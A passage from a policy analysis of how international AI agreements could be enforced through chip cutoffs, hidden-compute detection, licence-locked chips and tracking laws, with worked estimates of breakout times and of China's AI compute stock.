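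A threat to cut off chips would be easier to believe during those first six months, but the cutoff would also have to do enough harm to deter cheating. In the game, successful cheating scores 0.7 more than complying, so a follower certain to be caught would have to lose at least 0.7 from the cutoff. If the chance of being caught were 50%, the loss would have to be at least 1.4, while everything a country values about surviving, apart from controlling AI, is worth 1. Trade sanctions on that scale are hard to imagine against a government that expects to control AGI within a year. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* also assumes that material penalties would be minor if the signatories cannot switch off each other's chips, and expects reputation to be the main reason to comply.

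### Copying or computing

If the follower gets 81% of its initial progress from copying, cutting off its chips leaves most of that progress intact. Gan tests this by changing one source of progress at a time. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity raises its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3. Cutting the speed of its own research by a quarter raises it to 13.5 months, and halving diffusion raises it to 14.9.

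Some of those changes are harder to achieve than others. Research speed in this model rises with the square root of compute, so slowing research by a quarter would require removing about 44% of the follower's research chips, and a sales ban does not remove chips the follower already has. The total freeze in the table above (15.1 months) has about the same effect as halving diffusion, which would require the leader to improve its security and control more tightly who uses its models.

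Cutting off chips and protecting secrets work much better together. If the leader could stop the follower from copying anything, the follower would need about 20 months to catch up. If the leader also stopped chip deliveries, the follower would need about 39 months. A cutoff adds three months on its own, but about 18 when the follower has nothing to copy. Nobody could stop all copying, and the follower would already know much of what the leader had discovered before the pause, but even partial success at protecting secrets makes a cutoff more useful.

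All of this depends on the estimate that diffusion provides 81% of the follower's progress, a share nobody has measured. Gan derives it from the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time. A simpler calculation with the same catch-up time gives 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead. Both leads are within the AI Futures Project's range, so the follower could depend almost entirely on copying or make nearly half of its progress itself.

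The 81% copying share also implies that the follower does very little research of its own. Gan calculates that this research equals what the leader could do with 1.7% of its compute. That looks too low if China is the follower, because IFP put the American advantage in AI supercomputing capacity at about five to one. By Gan's formula for a follower that copies nothing, a country with a fifth of the leader's compute would close a six-month gap in about 8.7 months, or 11.3 if deliveries stopped on the first day. So if the 81% is too high, chips matter more to the follower, but the leader also has less time than in the main scenario.

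There is little direct evidence of how much copying helps developers. A common form is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security, measuring its contribution would require training the same Chinese model with and without the copied data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Outsiders also lack the data. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of extracting data from Claude on a large scale, but *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from the newsletter Interconnects, describes the effect of those campaigns as "very mixed".

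Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) doubts that copying can replace compute. It guesses that distillation lets a lab match broad frontier capabilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. Methods also spread in both directions, so the richer lab benefits too. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) likewise attributes frontier progress mainly to growth in training compute. It finds that a meaningful part of efficiency gains stays with the company that made them, and concludes that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume.

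These findings point to a weakness in Gan's equation. The diffusion term depends only on the gap between the two countries, so in the model a follower with no new chips copies just as fast as one with plenty. In practice, a developer needs chips to use what it copies. Epoch AI assumes that even a lab that instantly understood a rival's new method would need a training run of about three months to use it, and two Chinese companies it examined spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. A chip shortage would therefore slow copying as well as research, so the main scenario's estimate that a perfect cutoff gains three months is probably too low. How much too low depends on how far the follower could get with the chips already in its data centres.

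## A secret project under a US–China agreement

In Gan's model, a government that cheats can use every chip in its data centres. If two governments had already put almost all their chips under joint control, a cheating government would have only the chips it had hidden. *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes such an agreement, called Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* recommends this course but does not predict it. Its authors put the chance of something like it happening at 5% to 20%, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader.

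Joint control would work as a permanent chip cutoff against anyone outside the agreement. A secret project would get almost no new chips from the day the agreement began, so there would be no wait for a cutoff to take effect. Its breakout time would depend on how many chips it had hidden and how far it could get with them.

### Finding the chips

In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the Astral Codex Ten blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the Plan A scenario, describes how the two governments would control AI chips. They would begin with new chips. The few firms that design and make them are nearly all in the United States, China or countries that depend on one of the two. These firms would ship only to licensed customers, and both governments would send inspectors. Existing chips are harder to control, but most are in data centres too large to hide. The governments would trace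 the rest through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, then move everything to licensed data centres, called "whitesites", that the other side could audit. Alexander says the monitoring equipment would take one to two years to get ready. Kokotajlo expects the first batch to cost less than $10 billion.

Under the plan Alexander describes in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, chip factories, buyers and data centres would all have to register and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell. Phones and laptops would be exempt. The plan estimates that training one frontier model on such devices would take 5% to 10% of all those in the world, too many for any government to link together in secret. If production of consumer devices were heading for twice today's level, the plan would cap it or have the chips redesigned.

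Sales records are a weak point, as the processors missing from Megaspeed's sites showed. But chips that went missing years ago matter less as the world's stock grows. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up 3% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. The same chips would be 0.3% of the 200 million H100e projected in the scenario for the start of 2029. Smuggled chips would remain a large share only if smuggling kept growing as fast as legal sales.

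### How many chips China could hide

The plan's supplement on covert projects estimates that if diversion began a year before the deal and both governments acted competently, China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median is 1.5 million H100e. The supplement combines an estimate of diverted chips with a model of how fast AI research advances on a given amount of compute. The team says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

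In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, its project has about 500,000 H100e, compared with the median of 1.5 million. The median does not allow for the chance that the United States detects the project, which may explain some of the difference. Half a million H100e is still about as much as Epoch thinks smugglers brought into China in all of 2025, and more than half of Huawei's output in 2026.

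Alexander reports a simpler figure, that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The missing 1.5% is close to the top of the supplement's range, so it is best read as a cautious upper limit on what could stay hidden worldwide. He also writes that the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's own chips were under audit. That claim is much stronger and doesn't follow from the estimate. Before the deal, China would hold about 8% of the world's compute, or 16 million of the 200 million H100e. A hidden stock of 1.5 million would be about 9% of China's total, although some of it might be smuggled and never appear in China's official count.

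The supplement's estimate assumes that China diverts the chips. The United States would hold about 80% of the world's compute before the deal, so if it hid the same share of its chips, 9%, its secret project would have about 15 million H100e. Hiding that many would be harder, but most of them would already belong to a few American companies.

### Why half a million chips would take so long

By the plan's calculations, a hidden Chinese project would need more than a decade to reach superintelligence. Some readers found this baffling because, without a deal, the scenario's companies would get there by about 2031, roughly a year after the agreement stops them.

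The authors argue that a secret project would have far less compute than an ordinary one. Half of the 200 million H100e in 2029 would be used for AI research. If the leading developer had a fifth of that half, it would have 20 million, or 40 times as many as the secret project. The authors assume that ten times the compute makes this kind of research about five times as fast. At that rate, the secret project would need about 13 years to do one year of the leader's work.

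The table repeats the calculation for other stocks. The last column uses Gan's rule (four times the compute for twice the speed), which makes a shortage of chips less of a handicap. The leader's share is an assumption, so the figures are rough.

| Hidden chips (H100e) | Share of the world's 200 million | Years needed, by the scenario's rule | Years needed, by Gan's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 25 | 10 |
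| 500,000 | 0.25% | 13 | 6 |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 6 | 4 |
| 2.8 million | 1.4% | 4 | 3 |

The estimate of "more than a decade" therefore depends on the smaller stock in the scenario branch. With the supplement's own median instead, the hidden project would finish in about six years, and possibly four. The calculation leaves out failed chips that the project could not replace, which would slow it down, and methods it could copy from others, which would speed it up. A secret American project with 15 million H100e would need little more than a year.

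Even four years is much longer than the 12 months Gan allows a follower to catch up when its chips are free to use, and the extra time would help inspectors. If inspectors took five and a half years on average to find a hidden project, they would have a 90% chance of finding it within 13 years. To have the same chance within four years, they would have to find it in 21 months on average. The authors think inspectors would very likely detect a project of half a million chips at some point. They expect that by 2040, better lie detectors and ways of checking what a data centre is doing without exposing its secrets will rule such projects out.

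### Published research and late starts

Plan A would require companies to publish their AI research, so a hidden project could read almost everything the legal ones discovered. To limit this advantage, the plan would improve AI mostly by training on more chips, which, unlike algorithms, don't spread to secret projects. Regulators would also favour methods that work only at large scale. The finding by Gundlach and others suggests that such methods exist.

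This defence fails if someone finds a much more efficient way to train AI. By one common estimate, a human brain does about 10^15 operations a second. An H100 does at least as many, so 1.5 million of them would match more than a million brains if AI learned as efficiently as people do. Nobody knows how to build such a system, but a critic in a discussion of the plan hosted by the AI Futures Project thinks researchers would probably find a way and wants to forbid them from publishing. The project replied that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks. Another participant pointed out that even if Washington and Beijing kept the method secret between them, each could still use it without the other's knowledge.

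The estimate of how long a secret project would take also assumes an early deal. The authors say the prospects look very good if the deal starts a year before the Automated Coder. They are much more worried about covert projects if it starts when the Automated Coder arrives or later, because less of the work remains and a hidden project could take models that do research themselves. If the leader were three months from its goal at the time of the deal instead of a year, every figure in the table would shrink to a quarter, and a project with 1.5 million H100e would need about 18 months.

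An early deal may be hard to get. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. In the scenario, a president chooses the plan in 2028 or 2029, and Alexander expects politicians to ignore it until then. If Kokotajlo is right about the technology, an agreement that late could easily come too late for his estimate to hold. Governments could do some of the preparation before a deal. Kokotajlo wants the United States to regulate its own companies, track chips and protect whistleblowers before it asks China to do the same.

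### An open breach could take weeks

A government could also break the agreement openly and take over the declared data centres on its territory. It would then have far more chips than it could have hidden, and that declared stock would have been growing for years under Plan A.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, describes a plan that would pause software progress from about 2030 while the world's compute grew about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Under the scenario's rule, the software feedback loop would run 25 times as fast in 2033 as in 2030, and about 600 times as fast in 2040. A loop that would have taken a year before the deal would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. The defector could also start using all the dangerous methods that researchers had published and regulators had banned.

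Stopping deliveries would have almost no effect in that time. Compute would be growing about fivefold a year up to 2033, so a defector that received no new chips for two weeks would have only 6% less compute than planned. An agreement could hold a hidden project back for years and still leave an open defector needing only weeks, because the defector could seize the chips that make the legal projects so much stronger.

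The plan's answer is called mutually assured compute destruction. If the deal collapsed, each side would destroy the chips the other had added since the deal began. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, so that neither would have to bomb the other's homeland. Chips would also need regular permission from the rival country to keep running. Kokotajlo says the aim is to return everyone to their position before the deal.

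Davidson doubts this would work quickly enough. If inspectors needed several days to notice a breach, the defector might already have finished, or copied its models to another site before the data centres were bombed. It could also have troops ready to defend them.

Davidson worries most about whether the other side would carry out its threat to destroy a defector's data centres. Suppose the United States defected in 2040, when the plan gives it 35% of the world's compute and China 20%. Each country also keeps a reserve of older chips that the agreement does not put at risk, and the reserves match the countries' shares before the deal, 80% and 8%. If China destroyed the American data centres and lost its own in return, it would go from having about half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth. To stop the United States from rebuilding, it would also have to destroy factories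 and robots, and would lose its own. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the strikes without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then wipe out much of both economies.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that false alarms are a serious problem in any case. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, but experts could disagree for weeks about whether a training run breaks the agreement. A government whose economy depended less on AI might also start the destruction for reasons unrelated to safety. The paper finds no procedure in the plan for settling disputes without destruction. In one episode, an American president and Xi Jinping yell at each other until they agree to ban a new training method. A member of the team behind the plan replied that the team had debated how much structure to include, and that even this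 loose arrangement would be better than a race.

Davidson's alternative is to stop making chips and let software improve slowly. An open defector would then have no extra compute to seize. He leans towards starting this way because governments could add chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy chips they already had. However, better software is easier to steal than data centres, so his approach would help hidden projects more than Plan A does. The choice depends on whether open or hidden defection is more likely. If the two governments could not trust their means of destroying data centres within hours, Davidson would have the better case, since they would still have years to find a hidden project.

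### A stricter draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit that considers superintelligence an extinction risk, has published a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues that would stop AI development much earlier. The United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it can be done safely. The agreement would limit unmonitored clusters to 16 H100e and forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, roughly a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4.

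The limit on unmonitored clusters helps enforce the training cap. An H100 does about 10^15 operations a second in the arithmetic commonly used for training, so 16 of them at full speed would need two years to reach the cap, and someone with a small unmonitored cluster could not get far past it. A secret project with 500,000 H100e could reach it in about half an hour, so the cap's effectiveness depends on finding hidden chips.

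For that reason, chip factories need closer monitoring than individual sales. An unmonitored factory can add to a hidden stock every month, while a diverted shipment adds to it only once. A secret supply line running at the rate Epoch estimates for Huawei in 2026 would deliver 500,000 H100e in about seven months. China also has its own factories, so it could do this without buying anything abroad. Inspectors have few advanced factories to check, and a government would find it hard to buy the machines for a new one unnoticed.

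A cap on training would leave the chips in place, and they could go on serving customers in monitored data centres. Unless the coalition also limited production, the stock an open defector could seize would keep growing. But the defector would start further from its goal, because nobody would have legally trained a model anywhere near superintelligence. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up useful AI, surrender the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors, but they think racing to superintelligence would be worse.

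A hidden project would also gain more from cheating if everyone else had stopped developing AI. Under Plan A, legal AI keeps improving, so a secret project with 100,000 chips would stay far behind and gain little power over anyone. If everyone else had stopped for ten years, the same project could end up with the most capable AI in the world.

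## Controls that act on chips already delivered

Plan A's last resort against an open defector is to destroy the data centres it has seized. Under less drastic proposals, the other members could switch the chips off. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements. Four include kill switches, which stop a chip on command, and three include offline licensing, in which a chip keeps working only if its owner keeps renewing a licence.

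A kill switch can stop a chip sooner than a licence can, but only if the command reaches the chip. A government that has broken an agreement is unlikely to keep its machines connected to networks the other members can reach. A licence needs no command, because the chip stops by default unless the licence is renewed.

### Chips that need a renewed licence

Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a chip with thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, spread across it. Each block controls a simple operation the chip needs, such as routing data.

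To get a licence, a block generates a random number, and the chip's owner passes it to an authoriser, which could be a national regulator or the parties to an agreement. The authoriser signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and the block shuts down its part of the chip when the allowance reaches zero. The owner cannot use a licence twice, because the block generates a new number each time.

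To cut off a defector, the authoriser stops signing new licences. The denial lag is the time left on the defector's last licence. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that owners have time to restore a broken connection, though one variant of the design would use monthly ones. A defector that could choose when to leave would do so just after a renewal and have the full licence period before its chips were cut off.

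Even a monthly licence would act much faster than a ban on sales. A month after deliveries stopped, a fast-growing defector would be only about a tenth short of its planned compute, but if licence renewals stopped at the same time, every chip that depended on a monthly licence would be off. A chip also loses its remaining allowance whenever it loses power, so a defector that shut its machines down to move them would need new licences to restart them.

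The right licence length depends on how fast a breakout could be. In Davidson's calculation for Plan A, an open defector in 2033 might need only two weeks. A licence of a few days would expire in time to stop it, but a monthly one would not. Shorter licences make network failures more dangerous, though, because a long outage could stop chips whose owners had done nothing wrong.

No existing chip has these blocks. They use standard circuits, and Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100, but the factory has to build them in. He earlier proposed a version that runs in firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip's hardware, and relies on security features that chips already have. He still considers this the quickest option but thinks it would be weaker against a skilled attacker.

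*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms. It puts on-chip metering, which includes Petrie's design, in the second-lowest of four categories, for plausible ideas with no working prototype. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, and the research organisation RAND has suggested adapting those counters to enforce a licence. Ansari thinks this would be the cheapest option but the weakest against a determined opponent, because Nvidia designed the counters for debugging. He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip controls, and that the controls would take another four years to become widespread.

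### Keys held by several members

Every founding member would hold the kill switches in Forethought's plan, so a defector could switch off its partners' data centres as it left. If the United States left and both sides used their switches, each side would lose its half of the project's capacity, but the United States would still have its private companies' large stock of chips. A mutual shutdown therefore favours whichever member has the most chips outside the project.

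A licence can avoid this if it needs signatures from several members. Petrie recommends such a system mainly to protect the keys from theft, but it would also determine who can cut off whom. Suppose a licence needed signatures from seven of Forethought's nine founding members. A defector would need six allies to license its own chips, while the other eight members could keep theirs running. But any three members could stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign, or threaten to. If signatures followed Forethought's voting shares and a simple majority were enough, the United States, with 52%, could license itself.

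Shared licences would also shorten the time members need to reach a decision, because the chips would stop running unless members agreed to let them continue. If members disagreed about whether a breach had happened, the chips would stop, whereas under a sales ban deliveries would continue until members agreed to act.

The members would have to settle these rules before the chips were made. In Petrie's main design, the factory hard-wires the information each chip uses to recognise a valid signature, so nobody can later assign the chip to a different group. The members would also have to trust the design. Because Nvidia is American, America's partners would want to inspect the layout and take apart a sample of finished chips, as Petrie suggests.

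Cutting the electricity needs no new technology. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that once an agreement has gathered chips into monitored sites, the operator can cut power to a whole site from one point. In theory this takes minutes. But their analysis leaves out sovereignty, and if the host country is the defector, the operator has to obey its police.

### Nvidia's location checks

The location check is the only one of these controls already on sale, and it cannot disable a chip. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI chips ("neoclouds") to use Fleet Intelligence. This tool, introduced in 2025, lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Earlier that month Nvidia had made it compulsory for Southeast Asian firms that wanted to be official cloud partners, according to Infobae's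 *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026).

Fleet Intelligence estimates a chip's location from network delay rather than satellite positioning. According to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*, each Nvidia data-centre processor leaves the factory with a built-in digital certificate. The software collects readings such as power use, temperature and network delay, signs them with the certificate and sends them to a verification server. Signals take longer to travel further, so the delay gives a rough location, probably good enough to identify the country.

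Accounts differ on who sees the location data. CafeF says Nvidia and BIS compare it with the site named on the export licence. Infobae, citing Bloomberg, says customers do not have to share locations with Nvidia or the US government by default. If that is still the case, a missing chip might go unnoticed until the next audit. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers that fail to comply.

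Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 processors. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten report worldwide, using Epoch AI's data. Wider coverage would help inspectors find chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that owned them, but the large data centres it identified held only 15% of the total.

In a cutoff, location checks could make smuggling through third countries easier to notice and so lower the leak rate. They would not help against a government that openly took over the data centres on its own territory, because the chips would still be in their licensed locations.

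### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to making some form of chip tracking compulsory. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking.

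By early December, the bill was not yet law, but congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, according to Eastland's Bloomberg story *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The same package includes the Match Act, which would require companies such as ASML to get American permission before servicing restricted machines that Chinese factories already have.

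*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered in June, shows how limited the requirement could be. Commerce would have a year to impose it and could accept site audits or company attestations instead of a signal from the chip. The amendment does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, geofencing (which stops a chip from working outside an approved area) or any location check that needs new hardware. It exempts chips in the United States, so it would not help against an American defection. Commerce could also waive the rules if they put American companies at too great a disadvantage to foreign chipmakers.

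Rehman (2026), a blogger who says she has no legal background, criticizes the March version of the act in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. She objects that inspections need only be "periodic", which might give owners time to move chips before inspectors arrive. She also calculates that Commerce might not require stronger mechanisms until about four years after the act passes. The June text keeps both features, so an act passed in December 2026 could leave exported chips without stronger protection until the end of 2030.

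### Whether buyers would accept a lock

In August 2025 Nvidia said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). Nvidia argued that they would give hackers a way in. Petrie's design would need strong protection against that risk, because losing every copy of the signing keys would permanently disable the chips. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to object, because days earlier China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, had summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors in the H20.

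Beijing's later restrictions on the H20 are weak evidence that locks alone would drive buyers away, because Beijing also had domestic chipmakers to protect. A buyer with no good alternative might accept a lock. Chinese firms have paid several times the normal price for Nvidia hardware, but their government might still forbid them to depend on a chip that Washington could turn off. Members of a joint project would have more reason to accept locks, especially if everyone's chips carried the same one.

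The greatest uncertainty is whether a lock would hold against a government that holds the chips. Petrie designed mainly for a secret private project with about $1 billion, and treats a government openly trying to unlock its chips as a more ambitious target. Nobody has built the design, so it has not been tested against either. Ansari argues that the realistic standard is hardware that shows signs of tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, rather than tamper-proof hardware. Those signs would expose a government cheating in secret, but would be of little use against one that had openly left the agreement.

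### How many years of sales it would take

Most proposed locks would come only with new chips, so their reach depends on how fast new chips outnumber old ones. By the count used earlier for cloud rentals, buyers acquired about 20 million H100e from 2022 to 2025. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to add about 23 million in 2026, which would multiply installed compute by about 2.15 in a year. *AI 2040* projects 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, which implies the same growth rate for two more years.

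If compute grows by a factor of g each year and every new chip has a lock, the locked share after t years is 1 − 1/g^t. The table gives the time needed, assuming nobody retires old chips.

| Growth of installed compute | Years until half has locks | Years until 90% has locks |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold a year (Gan's assumption) | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 2.15-fold a year (recent sales) | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| 1.5-fold a year | 1.7 | 5.7 |

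At the recent rate of sales, most of the world's compute would have locks after one year of selling locked chips. Developing the locks would take longer. If firms started in December 2026 and needed 18 months to four years, half of all compute would have locks sometime between spring 2029 and late 2031, after Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated AI research.

The real dates would probably be later, because chipmakers would add locks to one product at a time. Buyers who expected the locks might also stockpile unlocked chips, as Huawei did with memory. Chinese factories would presumably not build in a lock that foreigners controlled.

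Locking half of a defector's chips would also delay a breakout less than one might expect. By Gan's rule for research speed, a breakout that would have taken 12 months would take about 17. With 90% of the chips locked, it would take a little over three years.

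## The cases compared, with a worked calculation

A licence lock could stop a defector's chips within days, but no chip on sale has one. The cutoffs that suppliers could order today are slower or affect only part of what a defector uses. The table's middle column gives the lag a prepared coalition could hope for if it acted without warning and left no gaps in its rules. The right-hand column gives the historical lag, mostly from the US controls on China.

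| What the suppliers cut off | Best case for a prepared coalition | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Finished chips | About 9 months until the defector has half the compute it planned | About three years from the first ban until Nvidia's legal sales to China had nearly stopped |
| High-bandwidth memory | 8 to 11 months | 18 to 21 months, using Epoch AI's figures for Huawei |
| Smuggling routes | Under two weeks for Nvidia to pause deliveries to nearby countries | 26 to 29 months until prosecutors brought charges in two cases |
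| Rented computing power | One day | 52 months from the first chip rule to the deadline for existing rentals |
| Chipmaking equipment | Years, unless suppliers also stop servicing the machines | Two to three years for memory tools, five to nine for extreme ultraviolet machines |
| Chips with licence locks | A few days to a month | None yet; half the world's compute might have locks between 2029 and 2031 |

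The calculation below gives the 9 months for finished chips. The best case for memory is the 18 to 21 months that Huawei's stockpile lasted, minus the ten months' supply that Huawei received in the four weeks between the US announcement and the deadline.

Most of the gap between the two columns comes from governments that hesitated or left openings, and a coalition could avoid much of it by agreeing its response in advance. Advance agreement would help less with equipment. IFP calls halting the growth of China's AI chipmaking the best way to maximise the American advantage "in the long term", and the lags in the table show why the benefit would take that long.

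### Breakout times and their starting points

Estimates of breakout time run from two weeks to 13 years, mainly because they start from very different positions.

| Estimate | What the defector starts with | Where the race ends | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | A superhuman coder and no increase in training compute | AI vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task | 13 months (80% range: 3 months to over 70 years) |
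| Eth and Davidson's formula | AI that does all AI research, a fixed set of chips, and software that takes a month to double in efficiency the first time | Software 32 times as efficient | Just under 3 months with returns of 2, 31 months with returns of 0.5 |
| Gan, country level with the leader | The Automated Coder | AI that surpasses human scientists in every field | 18 months with chip deliveries, 32 without |
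| Gan, follower | Models six months behind a leader that has just paused | Equality with the paused leader | 12 months with deliveries, 15 without |
| Gan, the same follower two years later | The same models and 16 times the chips | Equality with the paused leader | 5.7 months with deliveries, 6.6 without |
| *AI 2040*, hidden project | 500,000 H100e, with a year of the leader's work still to do | Superintelligence | 13 years, or 6 by Gan's rule for research speed |
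| Davidson, open breach of Plan A in 2033 | All the declared data centres on its territory | The end of a software loop that would have taken a year in 2030 | Two weeks |

The estimates also have different endpoints. The follower who needs 12 months only catches up to a frozen model, while Kokotajlo and Lifland's 13 months end with AI far beyond any human ability. None of these estimates is based on an actual breakout.

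The safety margin is the time a defector needs to break out minus the time a chip cutoff takes to work. This calculation is valid only if the defector needs the chips it is denied, so for each case we also need to know how much more compute the defector requires.

### How far a cutoff pushes compute below plan

Suppose a defector has a stock C on the day of the cutoff, and that the stock would have grown at a constant rate g. After t years it would have had C·e^(gt), so the chips it expected to gain are C·(e^(gt) − 1). If a share L of those still arrives, its stock is C·(1 + L·(e^(gt) − 1)). Dividing by the planned stock gives

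compute relative to plan = L + (1 − L)·e^(−gt)

The exponential term shrinks as the old chips become a smaller part of what the defector had planned to own. However long the cutoff lasts, the defector's compute never falls below a fraction L (the leak rate) of the plan.

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, so g is ln 2.5, or about 0.92 a year.

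| Leak rate | Time until compute is half of plan | Time until it is a tenth of plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 months | 30 months |
| 14% (the rough estimate for smuggling into China) | 11 months | Never |
| One third | 18 months | Never |
| One half or more | Never | Never |

Even with no leaks, the defector's compute does not fall but stays at its level on the day of the cutoff. With a leak rate of one third, it reaches 1.5 times its original size after one year and 2.75 times after two, though that is only 44% of plan. A government that measured success by this shortfall would see its policy working while the defector's compute kept growing.

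The 2.5-fold rate describes new sales worldwide, not the installed stock. If sales kept growing at a constant rate, the stock would eventually grow at the same rate. The stock has recently grown faster because sales had risen so steeply before. It tripled worldwide in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. At that rate the halving takes less than 8 months.

Leading developers' compute has grown faster still. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI's compute grew from 103,000 H100e in 2023 to 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025, about fourfold each year. That fits the six-month doubling Gan assumes, but is much faster than the 2.2-fold growth in Epoch's other estimate for OpenAI. If a defector had planned to grow at OpenAI's recent rate, a chip cutoff would leave it with half its planned compute after six months.

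Counting compute in H100-equivalents may also understate the loss for a defector that relies on automated researchers. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and data links, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute counted in the usual way grew 2.6-fold. After five and a half months, a defector that had expected to keep up with the world in agent capacity would have half of what it had planned.

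Installation delays help the defector. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, delivered chips can take weeks or months to start working in a data centre, so chips that arrived just before the cutoff would keep coming online after it. If installation takes two months, the halving moves from month 9 to month 11.

### Chips that wear out

The formula so far assumes that chips never fail or retire. If they do so at a rate d, and the defector would have bought replacements as well as new capacity without the cutoff, then the cutoff blocks the replacements too, and g + d replaces g in the formula.

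Published counts of Chinese compute do not give a failure rate. IFP finds that chips train frontier models for about four years, which suggests a rate of 25% a year. This is a high estimate, since a lab that couldn't replace its chips would keep them running longer. At that rate, with no leaks, compute falls to half of plan after 7 months instead of 9, and to a tenth after 24 instead of 30. With a one-third leak rate, it falls to half after 14 months instead of 18.

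Retirement therefore changes the timing of a cutoff by only a few months, because the defector loses much less compute from retired chips than from missed growth. But retirement does make its absolute compute fall. With no deliveries, 78% of its original chips would still work after a year and 61% after two. Smuggled chips could wear out faster than legal ones because Nvidia would not service them, although ChinaTalk notes that nobody knows how well other engineers could repair them.

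### China's compute as a starting stock

Converting these percentages into chips requires a starting stock, and China is the only plausible target whose chips analysts have counted carefully. Two ChinaTalk analysts did so in 2026. Aqib Zakaria added up every source of chips, and Nick Corvino worked backwards from the AI that Chinese companies train and run. Both arrived at about 2.8 million H100e before comparing notes.

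| Source of compute | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.35 million |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The figures for legal purchases are the most reliable, because the sellers are public companies. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which add only 224,000 H100e. The 116,000 H800s it bought in a single year add more than half as much compute.

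Huawei accounts for 700,000 of the 904,000 Chinese H100e, almost ten times as much as the next maker, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI compute in China, at least on paper, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The smuggling estimate is much less stable. Zakaria's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e when the Super Micro charges became public. If Epoch AI's median of 660,000 H100e for all smuggling up to 2025 is right, China's total would be about 3.05 million.

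Corvino's ChinaTalk count starts with the chips needed to answer every request to Chinese AI systems, including chatbots, company software, video generation and surveillance. He estimates that this would keep 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. Chips that serve users sit idle at night and between requests, so he assumes they are busy 55% of the time, which raises the number China needs to 431,000.

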